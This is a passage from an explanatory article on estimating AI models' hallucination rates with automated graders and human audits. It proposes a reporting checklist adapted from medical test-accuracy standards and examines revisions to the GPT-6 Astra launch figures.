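| Corrected with each model's own audit | 10.8% | 7.7% | 29% |

### What the result still assumes

The corrected figures depend on the reviewers being right. If the reviewers raise no false alarms but catch 90% of the old model's faults and only 64% of the new model's, the gain disappears. The developer could check for a difference that large by planting known faults in both models' responses and comparing the share that reviewers catch.

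A few undecided cases can change the measured gain substantially, because each passed response that reviewers check for the new model represents 23.5 responses. If reviewers had been unable to decide on ten of the passed responses they labelled sound, counting those ten as faulty would raise the new model's fault rate from 7.7% to 10.0% and remove most of the gain.

The interval assumes that reviewers labelled every response they were given, or that the ones they skipped were typical. It also treats responses as independent, so it is too narrow if many prompts came from the same few users. Even if both assumptions hold, the interval is approximate because there were only eight missed faults for the old model. The result applies to the kinds of prompt in the sample, which may not include the ones a particular customer cares about.

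An accurate announcement would include the drop in the share of responses with a false claim, from 10.8% to 7.7%, a reduction of 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.7 to 5.5). It would also include the grader's sensitivity, which was 84% on the old model and 51% on the new one, and the number of human labels used for the estimate, which was 600 per model.

### What a report should contain

Medicine has standard lists of what a study of a test must disclose. The STARD 2015 list from Bossuyt and colleagues has 30 items, chosen to help readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply elsewhere. Some, such as funding, would apply to any medical study. *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for summarising reviews of test accuracy, includes several that are specific to tests, including the reference standard, the cut-off for a positive result and the handling of missing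 results. QUADAS-2, a 2011 tool for readers of test accuracy studies, covers bias in four areas: the selection of patients, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. The last area includes patients who received a different reference test or dropped out of the analysis.

The STARD checklist includes any analysis of how a test's accuracy varies, but researchers don't have to do one. Comparing two models requires such an analysis, so Fiedler asks for the grader's sensitivity, specificity and J, and for the difference in J between the models, all with confidence intervals. In the worked example, J falls from 0.80 to 0.49, and the interval for the difference is about 0.16 to 0.47. Fiedler also asks developers to state whether they corrected each model's score with that model's own labels or used one set for both, and to justify using a shared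 set. Unlike STARD, Fiedler's checklist doesn't cover how the human labels were made.

The table combines these sources, adapted to a comparison of two models.

| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Definition of the fault, and the unit counted | A fall that comes from shorter answers or a looser definition |
| Source and number of the prompts | Prompts chosen because the old model failed on them; differences due to chance |
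| Version, reasoning effort, tools and system prompt for each model | A gain that comes from the setup |
| Grader's version, instructions and cut-off for a flag | Labels that changed between the models; a cut-off chosen after seeing the results |
| Reviewers' expertise, rules and time per response, and whether they saw the grader's verdict | Missed faults; incorporation bias |
| Number of flagged and passed responses checked for each model, and how they were chosen | Verification bias |
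| Undecided, skipped and refused responses, and how they were counted | Exclusions that favour one model |
| Grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each model | Differential error |
| Raw and corrected rates, and whose labels the correction used | A shared correction that enlarges the bias |
| Confidence intervals, and which sources of chance they include | False precision |
| Analysis plan written in advance, with all the planned results | Selective reporting |

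If a developer can publish only one of these in full, it should publish the counts. Studies that follow STARD report a table of the index test's results against the reference standard's. The equivalent here is six numbers per model: the total responses, the number flagged, and, for both flagged and unflagged responses, the number checked and the number found faulty. The 12 numbers for the two models are enough to reproduce every estimate in the worked example, and readers can also use them to apply a different correction.

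A developer that relies on a latent class model has no trusted labels to tabulate, so it must report other information instead. *STARD-BLCM* (Kostoulas, Nielsen and colleagues, 2017) extends the STARD checklist to Bayesian latent class models. Two studies that followed the extension show what it leads researchers to disclose.

*Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, a study of a bacterial infection in cattle and buffaloes, defines its hidden "true status". An animal counts as infected if the bacterium ever persisted long enough to produce a detectable immune response, even if the animal recovered years ago. A developer using a panel of graders should likewise define the hidden class, so that readers can tell whether the model measured the wrong fault.

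*Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* justifies its assumption of conditional independence by stating that the three tests have different targets. However, two of the tests look for antibodies, so they may miss the same patients. Readers can find this weakness more easily because the paper gives its reason. Developers should also report their priors and how much the result changes under other plausible priors and patterns of shared error, so that readers can tell whether it comes mainly from the assumptions.

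Publishing a checklist improves reporting only modestly. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD checklist appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of bedside ultrasound and found that they reported 19.7 of the 30 items on average. Only five mentioned following STARD. Medical journals can require a completed checklist before they publish a study, but AI developers publish their own announcements.

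### GPT-6 Astra's changing hallucination rate

For example, OpenAI omitted these details when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post and found that the reported hallucination rates for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed twice in about a day.

| Time (US Eastern) | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference | Reduction |
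|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 pm | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| 3 September, 5:20 pm | 2% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint (the saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the evaluation run. It also said it had made fixes so that the figures would be its best estimate of how the models available to users perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the company Snorkel AI, thought such late changes were unsurprising and said that variation in the grader's verdicts was one possible cause. The final figures are less flattering to Astra than the ones they replaced, so the episode provides little evidence of manipulation.

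But noise of a few points is a serious problem for a rate of 4.2%, and readers need to know the number of prompts to tell whether noise explains the change. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give that number. A drop from 4.2% to 2% would be well within ordinary sampling error on 100 prompts. On 5,000, it would be far too large for sampling error to explain, even if the two runs had used different prompts, so something in the setup must have changed.

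The grader's version also matters. Both models' rates fell by two to three points in the second version, and the relative reduction grew from 66% to 79% while the difference in points shrank slightly. A grader that raised fewer false alarms would have roughly this effect. Removing some prompts that both models failed, or using different checkpoints, might also have it. In its explanation, OpenAI doesn't say which of these happened.

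The benchmark's scope is also unclear. OpenAI's launch post labels the figures "Internal hallucination benchmark" but doesn't describe the test. Elsewhere the post reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. The ratio of 12.2% to 4.2% is about the same, so the benchmark may cover only claims that a model makes about itself, although OpenAI doesn't say that the two tests are the same. TNW (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate" had fallen from 12.2% to 4.2%, which most readers would take to include false facts of every kind. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% on a knowledge test by the firm Artificial Analysis. Both tests found an improvement, but Astra's rate on the Artificial Analysis test was about twelve times its rate on OpenAI's benchmark.

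Chen suggested that companies should report what changed whenever they revise a benchmark figure. OpenAI already does some of this in Astra's system card. The card's change log records that OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September to correct a misconfiguration, but it doesn't include the old scores. OpenAI could have answered most of the questions about the hallucination rate with a similar note on the launch post.

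### Reasons to doubt a published gain

Readers have the most reason to doubt a gain when nobody has checked a random sample of the new model's passed responses, especially if the developer trained the model against the same grader or a closely related one. They can still use the tipping-point calculation in that case.

A narrow confidence interval around raw flag rates does not mean the measured gain is accurate. In the worked example, 10,000 responses leave little sampling error, so the usual interval for the difference between 12% and 6% runs only from 5.2 to 6.8 points, which excludes the corrected estimate of 3.1.

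A gain reported as corrected also needs checking. In the example, the pooled correction exaggerated the gain more than the raw flags did, and a reader could not have known this without being told whose labels the correction used. Fiedler warns developers against picking whichever method gives the most favourable estimate. Reporting the corrected figure without the raw one makes such a choice harder to notice.

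When a percentage reduction is reported without the underlying rates, readers may not see that the numbers are very small. If a grader flags 20 of 10,000 responses from the old model and 10 of 10,000 from the new one, the reduction is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from a 77% reduction to a 7% increase.

Choosing the best of several results also creates false gains. The scores in the Astra launch post are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the model's reasoning settings. Suppose a model has a true fault rate of 4% at each of five settings, and the developer tests each setting on 500 prompts. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 3%. If the developer tested an equally good older model at only one setting, the new model would appear to have about a quarter fewer faults. The developer can remove most of this false gain by testing both models at the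 same settings, or all of it by choosing a single setting for both in advance.

Finally, the two models may have been tested with different setups. OpenAI's launch post compares Astra's 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with Sol's 7.8%. As TNW pointed out, Astra's score came from software that OpenAI adapted to its own models, while Sol's came from the benchmark's standard software, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement is large either way, but a difference in setup could account for all of a claimed gain of a few points.
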